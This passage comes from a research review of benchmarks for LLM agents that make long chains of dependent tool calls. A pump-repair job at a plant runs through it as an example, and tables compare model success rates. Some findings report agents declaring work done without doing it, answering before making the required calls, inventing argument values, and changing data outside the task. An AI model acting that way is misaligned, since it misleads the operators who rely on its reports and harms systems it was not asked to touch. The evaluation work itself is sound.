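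It is harder to tell how often past errors cause new ones in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of them looked like cases of this effect. In a typical case, an agent kept rewording the same useless search. But an agent may repeat itself for other reasons, such as failing to find a better approach.

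Deleting old messages can limit the damage. It improved accuracy in the running-total task because only the latest total mattered. But the pump agent still needs the pump number from call 1 at call 8, so a plant that deletes old messages would have to keep a list of current values.

GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 numbers in a row but completed only 15% of FuncBenchGen tasks with 20 calls. The two tests differ in many ways, but importantly, FuncBenchGen requires the model to work out the order of the calls. GPT-5's most common error there was calling a function before its input was available, which is arguably a planning mistake. This is a good reason to give an agent the plant's procedure instead of only a list of functions.

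### Chains with realistic functions

*ComplexFuncBench* uses 43 real functions from the travel site Booking.com. A user might ask for a sightseeing tour near a hotel and a taxi an hour after the tour ends. Each task starts from a single request and takes an average of 5.07 calls over 3.26 steps. The 1,000 tasks come from only 100 templates, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

Annotators recorded the shortest solution for each task and deleted search results that would have allowed another one. The checker accepts a call if it is identical to an expected call, if it returns the same result, or if GPT-4o judges the two equivalent, as with "NY" and "New York". Any other call gets an error message.

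This is more lenient than FuncBenchGen because an agent that sends a wrong value finds out immediately and can correct it. But it is also stricter, since even a sensible extra search returns an error message if it isn't part of the recorded solution.

The best model in the original comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 61.0% of the tasks and got 79.3% of the calls right. At an average of about five calls per task, the compounding formula predicts that it would complete only 31%. The actual rate is higher partly because errors cluster. One bad decision, such as stopping early, can make several calls count as wrong because the agent never makes them.

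Wrong values were the most common error in all four models that the paper analyses in detail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also tended to answer before making all the necessary calls, which accounted for about a fifth of their errors. These models are from 2024, but newer ones are easy to check for the same fault. In the pump job, a model with this fault would report confidently on the repair without having booked a shutdown.

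*NESTFUL* tests chains of calls that the model writes in advance. It supplies working Python code for every function, so a tester can run the predicted calls and check the final answer. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, NESTFUL also scores partial solutions, which separates calls that look plausible individually from a chain that works. To pass, the model has to choose the right function and the right part of each earlier result. In the pump job, `check_stock` might return a part number and a shelf number, and a call that reserved the shelf number would fail.

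ToolComp, another older test, has 485 tasks that require dependent calls to tools such as a search engine and a Python interpreter. About a fifth of the tasks need seven or more calls. In July 2025, Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Enterprise)* listed OpenAI's o1 as the best model on the larger set of tools, with 70.1%. This average also covers many short chains, so we can infer little from it about how well a model handles a job of twelve calls.

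AppWorld and WorkBench, both from 2024, also start from a single request, but they check the final state of the data instead of comparing the agent's calls with a recorded solution. WorkBench covers office work such as email and calendars. AppWorld has agents write code to operate a simulated world of apps and people. *APIFlow-Bench* notes that AppWorld also tests for collateral effects and for reading a long list to its last page, but not for renewing an expired login. Checking the final data suits the pump job because its calls can be made in more than one order.

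### One call at a time or a program

An agent that writes a program can make several dependent calls without copying the values itself. The first three pump calls might look like this:

```python
alarm = get_alarm(alarm_id="A-7731")
history = get_sensor_history(asset_id=alarm["asset_id"],
                             sensor=alarm["sensor"], hours=72)
pattern = check_anomaly(readings=history["readings"])
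print(alarm["asset_id"], pattern)
```

The program passes the pump number on exactly, so the model cannot miscopy it between these calls. The three days of readings also stay out of the model's context, which makes the job cheaper. But when the model writes the program, it must use the alarm record's exact field name for the pump number, `asset_id`. If it uses another name, the program crashes or passes on the wrong value.

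Three papers from 2026 compared the two methods. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, used 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 functions, some of which change data. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, included 52 chains of 2 to 20 calls in a comparison of 14 models. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTool*, trained two versions of the same models on the same tasks, one to make single calls and one to write programs. They then tested both on real MCP servers. These are some of the success rates:

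| Test | Model | One call at a time | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai | Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% |
| Rai | Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| Rai | Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% |
| Patel and colleagues, chains | Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | 96.2% |
| Patel and colleagues, chains | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.5% | 73.1% |
| Patel and colleagues, chains | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, trained | 20.9% | 33.3% |
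| Du and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, trained | 24.2% | 35.3% |

Rai's results are the most relevant to the pump job, because the functions return data that later calls need. Agents that wrote programs used 70 to 90% fewer tokens than agents that made single calls. Part of this saving comes from the set-up, since the single-call agents had all 42 schemas in their prompt, while the others searched for the functions they needed. When both kinds of agent received the same few preselected functions, Qwen3.8-27B still completed 98.3% of the tasks with programs and 82.4% without. The advantage for Gemma in the table is small enough to be due to chance.

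These programs depended heavily on descriptions of what each function returns, which Rai wrote by hand. Without them, Gemma's success rate with programs fell from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron's from 55.5% to 16.0%, well below what either achieved with single calls. Qwen's rate hardly changed. Many function schemas, including the one for `get_sensor_history`, describe only the inputs, so a plant that wants its agent to write programs should add descriptions of the outputs. The simulated functions also returned results instantly and never failed, and the agents ran without reasoning, so results on real systems could differ.

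Patel and colleagues test longer but less realistic chains. Their functions return only the arguments they receive, so the model has to calculate the intermediate values itself. In one task, it computes the circumference of a circle and uses the result as the side length of a square. But a model can't calculate some values, such as whether a bearing is in stock, and has to get them from a function. The test therefore measures whether a model can write a long series of correct calls, but not whether it can use what one function returns in a later call.

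Even on this easier task, programs improved accuracy for only six of the fourteen models. They lowered it for seven and made no difference for one. The paper reports an 18.8-point advantage for programs on chains of at least twelve calls, but that figure comes from few examples, since there were only 52 chains in total. GPT-4.1 had the worst result, falling from 98.1% to 40.4% because of a trivial error. It wrote line breaks in its programs as ordinary characters, which made them crash. Programs roughly halved the time most models took.

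Du and colleagues found that programs helped most in financial analysis, which involves a lot of filtering and combining of data. The larger model's score there rose from 40.0% to 62.5%, but in managing code repositories it scored 21.4% with either method. Both methods had limits on conversation length and the number of calls, and packing several calls into one program let the agent do more before it reached them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the limits and would disappear in a shorter job.

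When the smaller model could choose between single calls and programs, it scored 26.9%, compared with 33.3% when it had to write a program even for one call. A simple, uniform method may suit small models better, although these tasks mostly involve finding information.

A program cannot handle a result it has no branch for, so Du and colleagues have it return control to the model whenever a result could change the plan. In the pump job, it would do so after the diagnosis and again after the stock check.

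How much errors compound may then depend more on the number of model outputs than on the number of calls. If the pump agent wrote four short programs and got each one right 97% of the time, it would complete 89% of the jobs, compared with 69% if it made twelve separate calls at the same reliability. But a program with three calls can go wrong in more places than a single call, so its reliability has to be measured separately.

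## The same work given all at once or turn by turn

Many models have a published score for conversations but none for long single-turn chains. Whether the conversation score can substitute for the missing one depends on how agents' performance changes when the same work arrives in several messages instead of one. Direct comparisons seem to disagree. Agents did better on desktop tasks when they received them one at a time, but worse on programming tasks when a user revealed the requirements gradually.

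The likely explanation is that a new message can do two different things. It can divide the work, by giving the agent the next complete part, or it can supply information that the user withheld and the agent already needed. Here is the pump job in all three forms:

| Form | First message | Second message | Third message |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | "Alarm A-7731 has gone off. Diagnose the fault, book the repair with the shutdown it needs, and tell the shift supervisor." | – | – |
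| Divided | "Alarm A-7731 has gone off. Diagnose the fault." | "Book the repair with the shutdown it needs." | "Tell the shift supervisor." |
| Withheld | "Book a repair for the pump with the alarm." | "I mean alarm A-7731." | "It needs a shutdown, and the supervisor should know." |

In the divided form, the agent can finish each part before it reads the next message. In the withheld form, it may choose the wrong pump after the first message and call out a technician before the second arrives.

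### Complete tasks, one at a time

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work divided into a series of tasks. It builds 347 series of two to four tasks from OSWorld, a public benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs such as spreadsheets and email. The paper calls each series a chain, but every task has its own instruction and starting files, so a later task may not need an earlier one's results.

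In one condition, the agent received all the tasks in one prompt and could divide a shared budget, equal to 75 steps per task, among them as it liked. In the other, it received one task per turn on the same desktop and had at most 75 steps for each.

| Model | Whole series completed, one prompt | Whole series completed, turn by turn | Single tasks completed, one prompt | Single tasks completed, turn by turn |
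|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

The first three models completed significantly more series when given the work turn by turn, while Gemini completed almost none either way. GPT 5.5's improvement on whole series is roughly what we would expect from its improvement on single tasks. If success on each task were independent of the others, per-task success rates of 49% and 63% would give series completion rates of about 14% and 26%.

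The agents also failed in different ways. Siu and colleagues had language models label the main cause of 320 failed runs, half from each condition. These are the most common causes, as shares of the failures:

| Main cause of failure | One prompt | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|
| The output exists but has a wrong value or format | 72% | 47% |
| The agent begins several tasks and leaves them all incomplete | 7% | 22% |
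| The agent does almost nothing in later turns and declares itself done | 1% | 15% |
| The agent keeps working on the first task | 8% | 12% |
| The agent writes scripts or tests instead of the output | 6% | 1% |

If the agent got the whole pump job in one prompt, its typical failure would be a work order with the wrong hour. If it got the job turn by turn, it might also reply "Done" to "Tell the shift supervisor" without sending a message. Such early stops made up 30% of Gemini's turn-by-turn failures and 22% of Opus's, but 2% of GPT 5.5's.

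Part of the turn-by-turn advantage may come from when the tasks were checked. The checker examined each task as soon as its turn ended, so an agent that overwrote the first task's file during the third task still passed the first. When all the tasks came in one prompt, the checker examined everything at the end, and the same mistake failed the series. Checking at the end is more realistic for a plant, because an agent that books a shutdown correctly and later cancels it by accident has still failed.

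The step limits also differed. An agent given all the tasks in one prompt could use all its steps on the first task, but it could also save steps for a difficult one, so the difference could have helped or hurt it. Each model attempted each series only once per condition. The agents worked from screenshots, with a mouse and keyboard, and some of their errors would not occur with function calls. The results are therefore better evidence that dividing work can help than of how much it would help in a plant.

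### Requirements that arrive late

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into short pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For function calling, they used requests from BFCL. One asks for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5 on Spotify. In the split version, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then names the artists, and only then gives the minutes for each. A model that answers too early has to guess how to divide the time.

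A third condition put all the pieces into one message as a list, to check whether the rewording alone caused errors. These are the average scores of three of the fifteen models on the function-calling requests:

| Model | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |

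The list did not lower scores, so the gradual disclosure caused the drop. Scores fell by an average of 39% across all models and six kinds of task. The true loss may be larger because, as Laban and colleagues note, a model could answer after every turn and received credit for its best answer. For a pump agent, a later correct answer is not enough, because a wrong early booking still has to be undone.

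The models tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then hold on to their first answer. They could often still do the task, but much less reliably. Scores in the best runs fell by about 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Splitting an instruction into just two pieces caused the effect in both models tested this way.

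These models are now old, but *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in newer ones. The study took 75 programming tasks from three benchmarks and gave each one to agents either with its full specification or through a simulated user. The user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's code, and adds requirements and corrections until the agent has the whole specification. Both conditions use the same checks on the final program.

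| Model | Full specification | Gradual requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The agents did worse turn by turn, despite doing more work. GPT 5.5 took almost four times as many steps, and its average cost per task rose from $2.78 to $9.84. When Raghavendra and colleagues had a language model label the failures, programming mistakes and forgotten requirements each accounted for about a third of the labels. Another 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, so the benchmark itself caused part of the drop.

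### Does the distinction explain the results?

If late information is the problem, dividing work should do no harm when each part arrives with the information it needs. Laban and colleagues tested this in their set-up with a translation task. A simulated user supplied ten German sentences, two at a time, and the model translated everything received so far. Later sentences rarely change the translation of earlier ones, so the model had almost everything it needed at each turn. GPT-4o scored 40.9 this way and 35.9 when it received all ten sentences at once, while GPT-4o-mini scored 42.1 and 41.7. The scores measure overlap with a reference translation and may miss inconsistencies between sentences. Still, the same two models did much worse when the user split up instructions, which is good evidence that dividing work and delaying information have different effects.

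Withheld information should also do less harm if the agent waits for all of it before starting. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) spread requirements over several messages but let programming agents begin only when the whole history was visible. The agents met all the requirements in 77.7% of runs, compared with 78.8% when one message contained everything. They did about as well when the user had replaced or cancelled an earlier requirement. This suggests that the damage comes mostly from starting too early, although the test covered only five tasks.

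Wu and colleagues also stress that 35 of 100 runs that succeeded with the single message failed with at least one of four equivalent histories. But agents that fail about a fifth of the time would often fail at least once in four more attempts just by chance.

A third study fits less neatly. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned single requests into conversations with three kinds of change. The user could reveal a detail late, correct one, or finish one task and switch to a related one. Here is GPT 5.5's accuracy on the final request when one kind of change occurred twice:

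| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complete message | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details revealed late | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details corrected | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Switch to a related task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |

When details arrive late, GPT 5.5 now loses few points in maths and database queries, but 19 in web search. In those two areas, switching tasks lowered scores the most. This is surprising because the user switched only after fully specifying the previous task, which looks like divided work.

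The results probably differ from *ChainWorld*'s because the new task reuses details from earlier messages without repeating them. When Tack and colleagues restated everything the user currently wanted at each turn, GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries after a switch rose from 65% to 75%. Dividing work is therefore safest when each message contains everything needed for the next part. In the pump job, "Book the repair" is riskier than "Book the repair of the bearing in pump P-204."

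Gradual disclosure also explains only part of the drop in *SWE-INTERACT*. When Raghavendra and colleagues tried a more cooperative simulated user, who gave most of the requirements at once, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks. They solved 25.3% and 22.7%, respectively, when the same model played the gradual user, and far more when given the original specification. The simulated user may have left out exact details when restating the specification, or the extra rounds of planning and review may have caused errors. With 75 tasks per run, these rates are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so it is hard to say how much of the drop each cause explains.

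The distinction correctly predicts the direction of the effect in most of these studies, but not its size or how fast the problem is shrinking. *SpecPath* and the maths results are encouraging, but *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) still found that frontier models did worse when users clarified, rejected or revised something than when the models received a matching single request. The loss could persist or grow in longer dialogues.

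### Collecting the information first

The simplest remedy is to gather the requirements before the agent starts. A plant could use a form with fields for the alarm number, the deadline and any restrictions on stopping the line, and send the completed form as one message. If a conversation has already gone wrong, Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then starting a new conversation with that summary.

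Restating the requirements in the old conversation helps less. GPT-4o averaged 59.1 on four kinds of task when the instructions were split across turns, and 76.6 when a final message repeated all the pieces. It scored 93.0 when it received the original instruction at the start. When the pieces were repeated, the model's earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation and may have continued to mislead it.

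Two other approaches change the system itself. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) adds a mediator that rewrites the user's ambiguous messages as explicit instructions. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) trains models to hold back an answer when they lack information, which raised performance from 62.6% to 75.1%. This gain supports the view that premature answers cause much of the performance loss in multi-turn conversation.

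A single-turn chain also begins with information missing, but the pump agent can look up the fault and the stock level before it acts. In the split conversations, a model could not know that the user was about to add something important. A low score on withheld requirements is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail the pump job, unless it also fails by acting before it reads the available data.

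### From a multi-turn score to a single-turn chain

If a benchmark's users withhold requirements that the plant would state at the start, the multi-turn score is likely to underestimate how well an agent would handle a single-turn chain. The score is likely to be an overestimate if the users divide the job into easy parts, as in BFCL's multi-turn test, because the agent then has less to plan and keep track of.

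The ranking of models changes less than their scores between the two conditions. In *ChainWorld*, the four models finished in the same order in both. In *SWE-INTERACT*, the same two models led clearly with either kind of user message, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from last place to third. The gaps among the lower three models are small enough that chance could explain that change.

Even the ranking can fail when the models are of different kinds. *ToolHaystack* compares short conversations with much longer ones, in which details needed for the last request lie among unrelated earlier tasks. Both kinds of conversation use the same target functions, but the long ones add distractions and sometimes change or omit a needed value. These are the shares of correct calls for six models:

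| Model | Type | Short conversations | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general-purpose | 83.3% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | general-purpose | 68.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | general-purpose | 74.1% | 23.2% |
| xLAM-2-32B | fine-tuned for function calling | 69.8% | 25.7% |
| ToolACE-2-8B | fine-tuned for function calling | 70.4% | 9.3% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | fine-tuned for function calling | 63.0% | 5.3% |

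(The paper labels the short conversations as BFCL in one place and as its own set in another. Most of the scores are exact multiples of 1/54, which suits a small set of its own better than BFCL's 200 conversations.)

Fine-tuned models showed the same weakness in the comparison with BFCL's multi-turn scores. *ToolHaystack* suggests that their training data did not prepare them for long, noisy conversations. Small size is another possible reason, since the two weakest models have only 8 billion parameters and the comparison includes no general-purpose model known to be that small. The larger fine-tuned model, xLAM-2-32B, did slightly better in long conversations than Llama-3.3-70B.

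All three fine-tuned models and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero when the conversation lacked a value that the function needed. They made a call anyway, sometimes to the wrong function and sometimes with a made-up value. In the pump job, an agent that did this might reserve a part number that appears in none of its results.

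## Planning when tools are many, hidden or faulty

In most of the examples so far, the pump agent had twelve functions, needed all of them and got correct results. An agent in a real plant may have hundreds of functions, see only those a search returns, and get yesterday's stock level from a function that reports no error. It then needs a plan it can change as it works.

### Grading the plan apart from the calls

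The most common way to test planning is to check only the outcome. This accepts any plan that works, but a failed run doesn't show whether the plan or a single call was at fault.

A tester can separate the two by giving the model a correct history and scoring only its next call, as *CONFETTI* does. T-Eval, a 2024 benchmark with 553 tasks and 15 tools, uses such histories in several of its tests and scores planning separately. API-Bank, from 2023, also scores calls inside recorded dialogues. At its hardest level, the model has to plan the job and find the functions with a search tool. *Beyond Function Calling* criticises T-Eval for treating tool use as question answering, since an agent at work has to continue from the results of its own earlier calls.

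The third method is to have the model write out its plan and compare it with a reference graph. The usual measure is graph edit distance, the smallest number of additions, deletions and changes that turn one graph into the other. The pump job has 12 calls and 18 arrows between them, which makes 30 elements. Suppose a plan leaves out the production schedule. To repair it, one would have to add a call and three arrows, so the distance is 4. One way to turn this into a score is to divide by the total number of elements in both graphs:

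```
Plan without the schedule:      1 − 4 / (26 + 30) = 0.93
Plan with two harmless reads:   1 − 4 / (34 + 30) = 0.94
```

The first plan may stop the line during an urgent order, while the second wastes a few seconds, yet their scores are almost equal. Similarity to a reference is useful for comparing models over many plans, but it can't show that a particular plan is safe.

*OrchestrationBench* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to everyday services such as travel and shopping, in English and Korean. A main model divides the user's request into workflows, marks which ones depend on others, and assigns them to specialist models that make the calls. If a user wants a flight and a hotel booked and the itinerary sent to colleagues, the workflow that sends the itinerary has to wait for both bookings.

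The benchmark scores execution in two parts. The first is whether the model rightly makes a call, asks for missing information or refuses. For example, it should refuse to book a dentist for 4:10 if appointments start only on the hour or half-hour. The second is how accurate the calls are, counting only the cases that get that far. These are the English scores of six models from 2025:

| Model | Plan | Decision to call | Calls |
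|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.850 | 0.724 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.792 | 0.857 | 0.808 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.773 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.744 | 0.860 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5 | 0.583 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.462 | 0.725 | 0.752 |

The models differ much more in planning than in calling tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned best but was among the worst at deciding whether to call a tool, so a buyer who judged models only on their plans would miss a serious weakness.

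Planning and calling scores are still correlated, at 0.92 in English across all 16 models. The correlation falls to about 0.67 without EXAONE-4.0-32B, which scored 0.057 for planning.

GPT-5's low planning score is suspicious because it ranked first for planning in another benchmark, *MCP-Bench*. Ahn and colleagues ran all reasoning models at low effort, which may have lowered GPT-5's score. GPT-5 may also have written workable plans that broke the benchmark's rules for splitting work, such as the rule that tasks must be separate workflows if the user has to give approval between them. Ahn and colleagues left out tasks with several solutions, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

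They also warn that their scores are probably too high for real use, because each test point starts from a correct history.

A tester can also simulate a plan without running the real agents. *OrchBench* (2026) does this for teams of agents and reports that its simulated results correlate with real execution, so testers can use simulation to discard bad plans before a full test. It also found that the quality of a plan depends less on the number of agents than on preserving information between dependent tasks.

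### Plans judged from the finished run

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 104 tasks using 28 live MCP servers with 250 functions. A language model then judges the agent's planning from a summary of the run. Each task comes with ten servers that it doesn't need, which add more than 100 distractor functions. In one task, a user asks why a type of melanoma becomes resistant to treatment, and the agent has to combine genetic data, research papers, clinical trials and reports of side effects.

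| Model | Calls that match the schema | Respects dependencies (0–1) | Avoids waste, works in parallel (0–1) | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 0.649 | 0.339 | 79 |
| o3 | 99.9% | 0.592 | 0.359 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 0.541 | 0.328 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 0.405 | 0.272 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 0.221 | 0.141 | 156 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models now perform similarly at basic execution and differ mainly in planning. The table supports this, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 are one point apart on schemas but far apart on dependencies. GPT-5's rating of 0.649 from a judge and its pass rate of 99.3% are on different scales, so they don't show that it plans much worse than it calls tools.

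The planning scores also depend on a single model, o4-mini, which wrote the tasks, analysed their dependencies and, by default, judged the agents using that analysis. An agent that found a different but equally good order of calls might lose marks. No model scored above 0.36 for efficiency, and GPT-5 made nearly three times as many calls as o3. In a plant where each database query is slow or costs money, o3 might be the better choice despite its lower overall score.

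### Hundreds of functions in view

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with 315 functions. More than 150 of them belong to seven simulated applications that keep their data between calls, including a shop, a chat service and a stock-trading service. Many functions work only after the agent has called others. To send a message, an agent may first have to speed up the network connection, find the recipient's user number, unblock the contact and obtain permission. The 47 tasks don't name any of the functions, and the hardest need more than 60 calls.

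The checker compares the data before and after the run. It counts the required changes (T), the required changes that the agent made correctly (M) and the changes to data that should have stayed the same (M_b):

```
completion rate   = M / T
misbehaviour rate = M_b / T
```

A run succeeds only if its completion rate is 1 and its misbehaviour rate is 0. If the pump job needed ten changes, and the agent made nine of them but also altered another pump's work order, the run would fail with a completion rate of 0.9 and a misbehaviour rate of 0.1.

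| | Tasks solved | Completion rate | Valid calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.6% | 97.7% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 85.8% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7% | 81.2% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 75.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 24.6% | 2.6 |

The human participants were three volunteers with long experience of agents, who used the same functions and documentation through a command line. Their success shows that the tasks are feasible. The best model made most of the required changes but still failed almost half the tasks, so plant operators who looked only at the share of changes completed would greatly overestimate its performance.

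Having many functions to choose from was a problem mainly for older models. When Li and colleagues increased the number of distractors from none to the full set, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 solved clearly fewer tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 held up well. *LongFuncEval* had found larger effects in 2025. Depending on the model, performance fell by 7 to 85% as the number of functions grew, and by 7 to 91% as the results the model had to read got longer.

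Long results may therefore be as much of a problem as long lists of functions. The pump agent would encounter them early, because three days of vibration readings can run to thousands of lines. In *MCP-Bench*, a model summarises each result before the agent continues, which keeps the context short but might drop the one reading that matters. A plant could avoid both problems by using a program to pass the readings directly to `check_anomaly`.

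Long function lists cost money even when they cause no errors. In *ComplexMCP*, the descriptions of all the functions take up about 30,000 tokens, which the model reprocesses at every step. Over twelve steps, that comes to roughly 360,000 tokens, though providers charge less for text they have already stored.

### Functions that the agent has to find

The usual way to shorten the list is retrieval, in which software searches the function descriptions and shows the model only those that seem relevant. Li and colleagues compared a single search based on the user's request with a search function that the agent could use whenever it wanted:

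| Functions shown | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 | Starting prompt, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55.3% | 41.8% | about 30,000 tokens |
| 30 best matches for the request | 13.5% | 11.3% | 3,544 tokens |
| 60 best matches for the request | 27.7% | 24.8% | 6,795 tokens |
| Agent searches as needed | 36.9% | 25.5% | 334 tokens |

Retrieval made both models perform much worse, probably because it finds functions that resemble the request and misses those the job needs first. In the pump job, a search for "book the repair" would find `create_work_order`, but perhaps not `get_manual_limits`, which supplies the deadline. The search used a small general-purpose language model, so performance might drop less with a better one. But there is little reason to use retrieval if all of a plant's function descriptions fit into the prompt.

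Some plants will have too many functions for that. In *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with no functions and has to search for every one. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks, and the shortest solution to each takes between five and nine different calls. The agent can search forwards from the information it has, backwards from the information it wants, or both. For the pump, a forward search would be "What can I look up with a pump number?", and a backward search would be "What gives me the date of a shutdown?"

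The benchmark has 1,665 functions, but only 185 of them work as intended. Each of these has five unreliable variants, such as one that reads outdated data or returns an estimate instead of the final value. Each variant's description states its fault, so a careful agent can avoid them. The remaining 555 functions are faulty replacements that appear only in a harder version of the test.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best without the replacements and solved 77.1% of the tasks. The table shows four other models and how their failed runs most often ended, leaving formatting errors aside:

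| Model | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Most common end of a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 31 | gives a wrong value as the answer (59%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 58 | keeps searching until the run ends (91%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 23 | says that it can't find the answer (77%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 19 | gives a wrong value as the answer (82%) |

Two models with almost the same score may thus be very different to work with. When GPT-5.4 fails, its output usually reports the failure, so a planner can take over. A failed run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash more often ends with a false answer, which could put the wrong part number into a work order.

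The search was not the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues also tested the small model Qwen3-8B on tasks that needed only one call, with the same search and the same unreliable variants, and it solved 86% of them. If the only added difficulty in longer tasks were that failures compound, it would solve about 47% of five-call tasks (0.86^5), but it solved none of the 327.

Failed runs also show that agents often overlook functions they have already found. Before 78% of the calls that made no progress, the agent had already seen a function that would have helped. Agents tended to choose from their latest search results, although the useful function had often appeared several searches earlier. A plant could perhaps help by repeating the list of all functions found so far, as the list of known values helped GPT-5 in FuncBenchGen, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

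Weaker models also relied too much on forward searches. Llama 3.1 8B made more than 16 for every backward search. Models that made a larger share of backward searches tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.80). With only ten models, this may just mean that strong models are better both at searching backward and at getting accurate results.

### Functions that stop working

In the harder version of *PlanBench-XL*, some of the functions on the way to the answer disappear from the search results. Faulty replacements take their place, of three kinds: one returns an error message, one returns a wrong value without any error, and one does a related but different job. Every task still has at least one solution. GPT-5.4's results fell sharply:

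| Condition | Tasks solved by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| No replacements | 51.9% |
| About one route to the answer left | about 30% |
| Only the longest route left | 11.4% |

The other three models in this comparison also did worse as routes disappeared. Part of the last drop came from task length, since longer tasks were harder even without replacements.

Functions that returned wrong values without an error message did the most damage. The agents never used the text returned after an error as an argument in a later call, but they used the false value in 42% of silent failures, and GPT-5.4 did so in 56%. Functions meant for a different job misled the agents far less often, because the function descriptions showed the mismatch.

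These silent failures should have been easy to notice, since they returned impossible values. In one example, the status of a refund is "tuna". Wrong values in a plant would look much more plausible, such as "2 bearings in stock" when a technician took both an hour ago.

When an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task, but most models gained less than five percentage points.

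ToolBench-X, the benchmark in *Beyond Function Calling*, covers a wider range of faults in 1,106 tasks, most of which need about four functions. Each task has one type of fault and at least one way around it. Here are the five types with an example from the pump job, and the scores of GPT-5.4 and the best of the twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite:

| Fault | Example in the pump job | GPT-5.4 | Doubao |
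|---|---|---|---|
| The function no longer matches its description | readings arrive in inches per second instead of millimetres | 51.8% | 46.8% |
| An argument gets lost or changed on the way | the sensor database never receives `hours` | 28.3% | 35.3% |
| The function crashes or times out | the maintenance system doesn't respond | 35.8% | 45.7% |
| The result has an unexpected format | "3 (packaging)" instead of "line 3" | 72.7% | 75.0% |
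| Sources disagree or are incomplete | two systems list different stock levels | 35.0% | 46.0% |
| All faults | | 45.3% | 51.3% |

The models handled odd formats fairly well but had great trouble with lost arguments. Artificial Analysis has found this fault in practice, in models hosted by some companies. When an agent makes a correct call and gets a strange result because an argument was lost, it has to suspect the software between itself and the tool.

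Five models attempted 200 of the tasks both with and without the faults. They scored roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher without them.

A second comparison shows why. After an agent failed a task, it got either a short hint about what was wrong with the tools or ten more steps without a hint. The hint raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while the extra steps raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, reached 84% with hints and 52% with extra steps. The agents could often work around a problem once they knew what it was, so their main weakness was diagnosing faults.

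In a plant, nobody would know in time that the agent needs a hint. But the software around the functions can often detect a fault before the model sees the result. For example, it could add the age of the data to every stock query:

```
bearing 004821 | in stock: 2 | last updated 19 hours ago | WARNING: older than 1 hour
```

This makes a silent failure visible. It is probably more worthwhile than allowing the agent more steps, although a plant would have to test whether its agent heeds the warning.

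### Retrying and giving up

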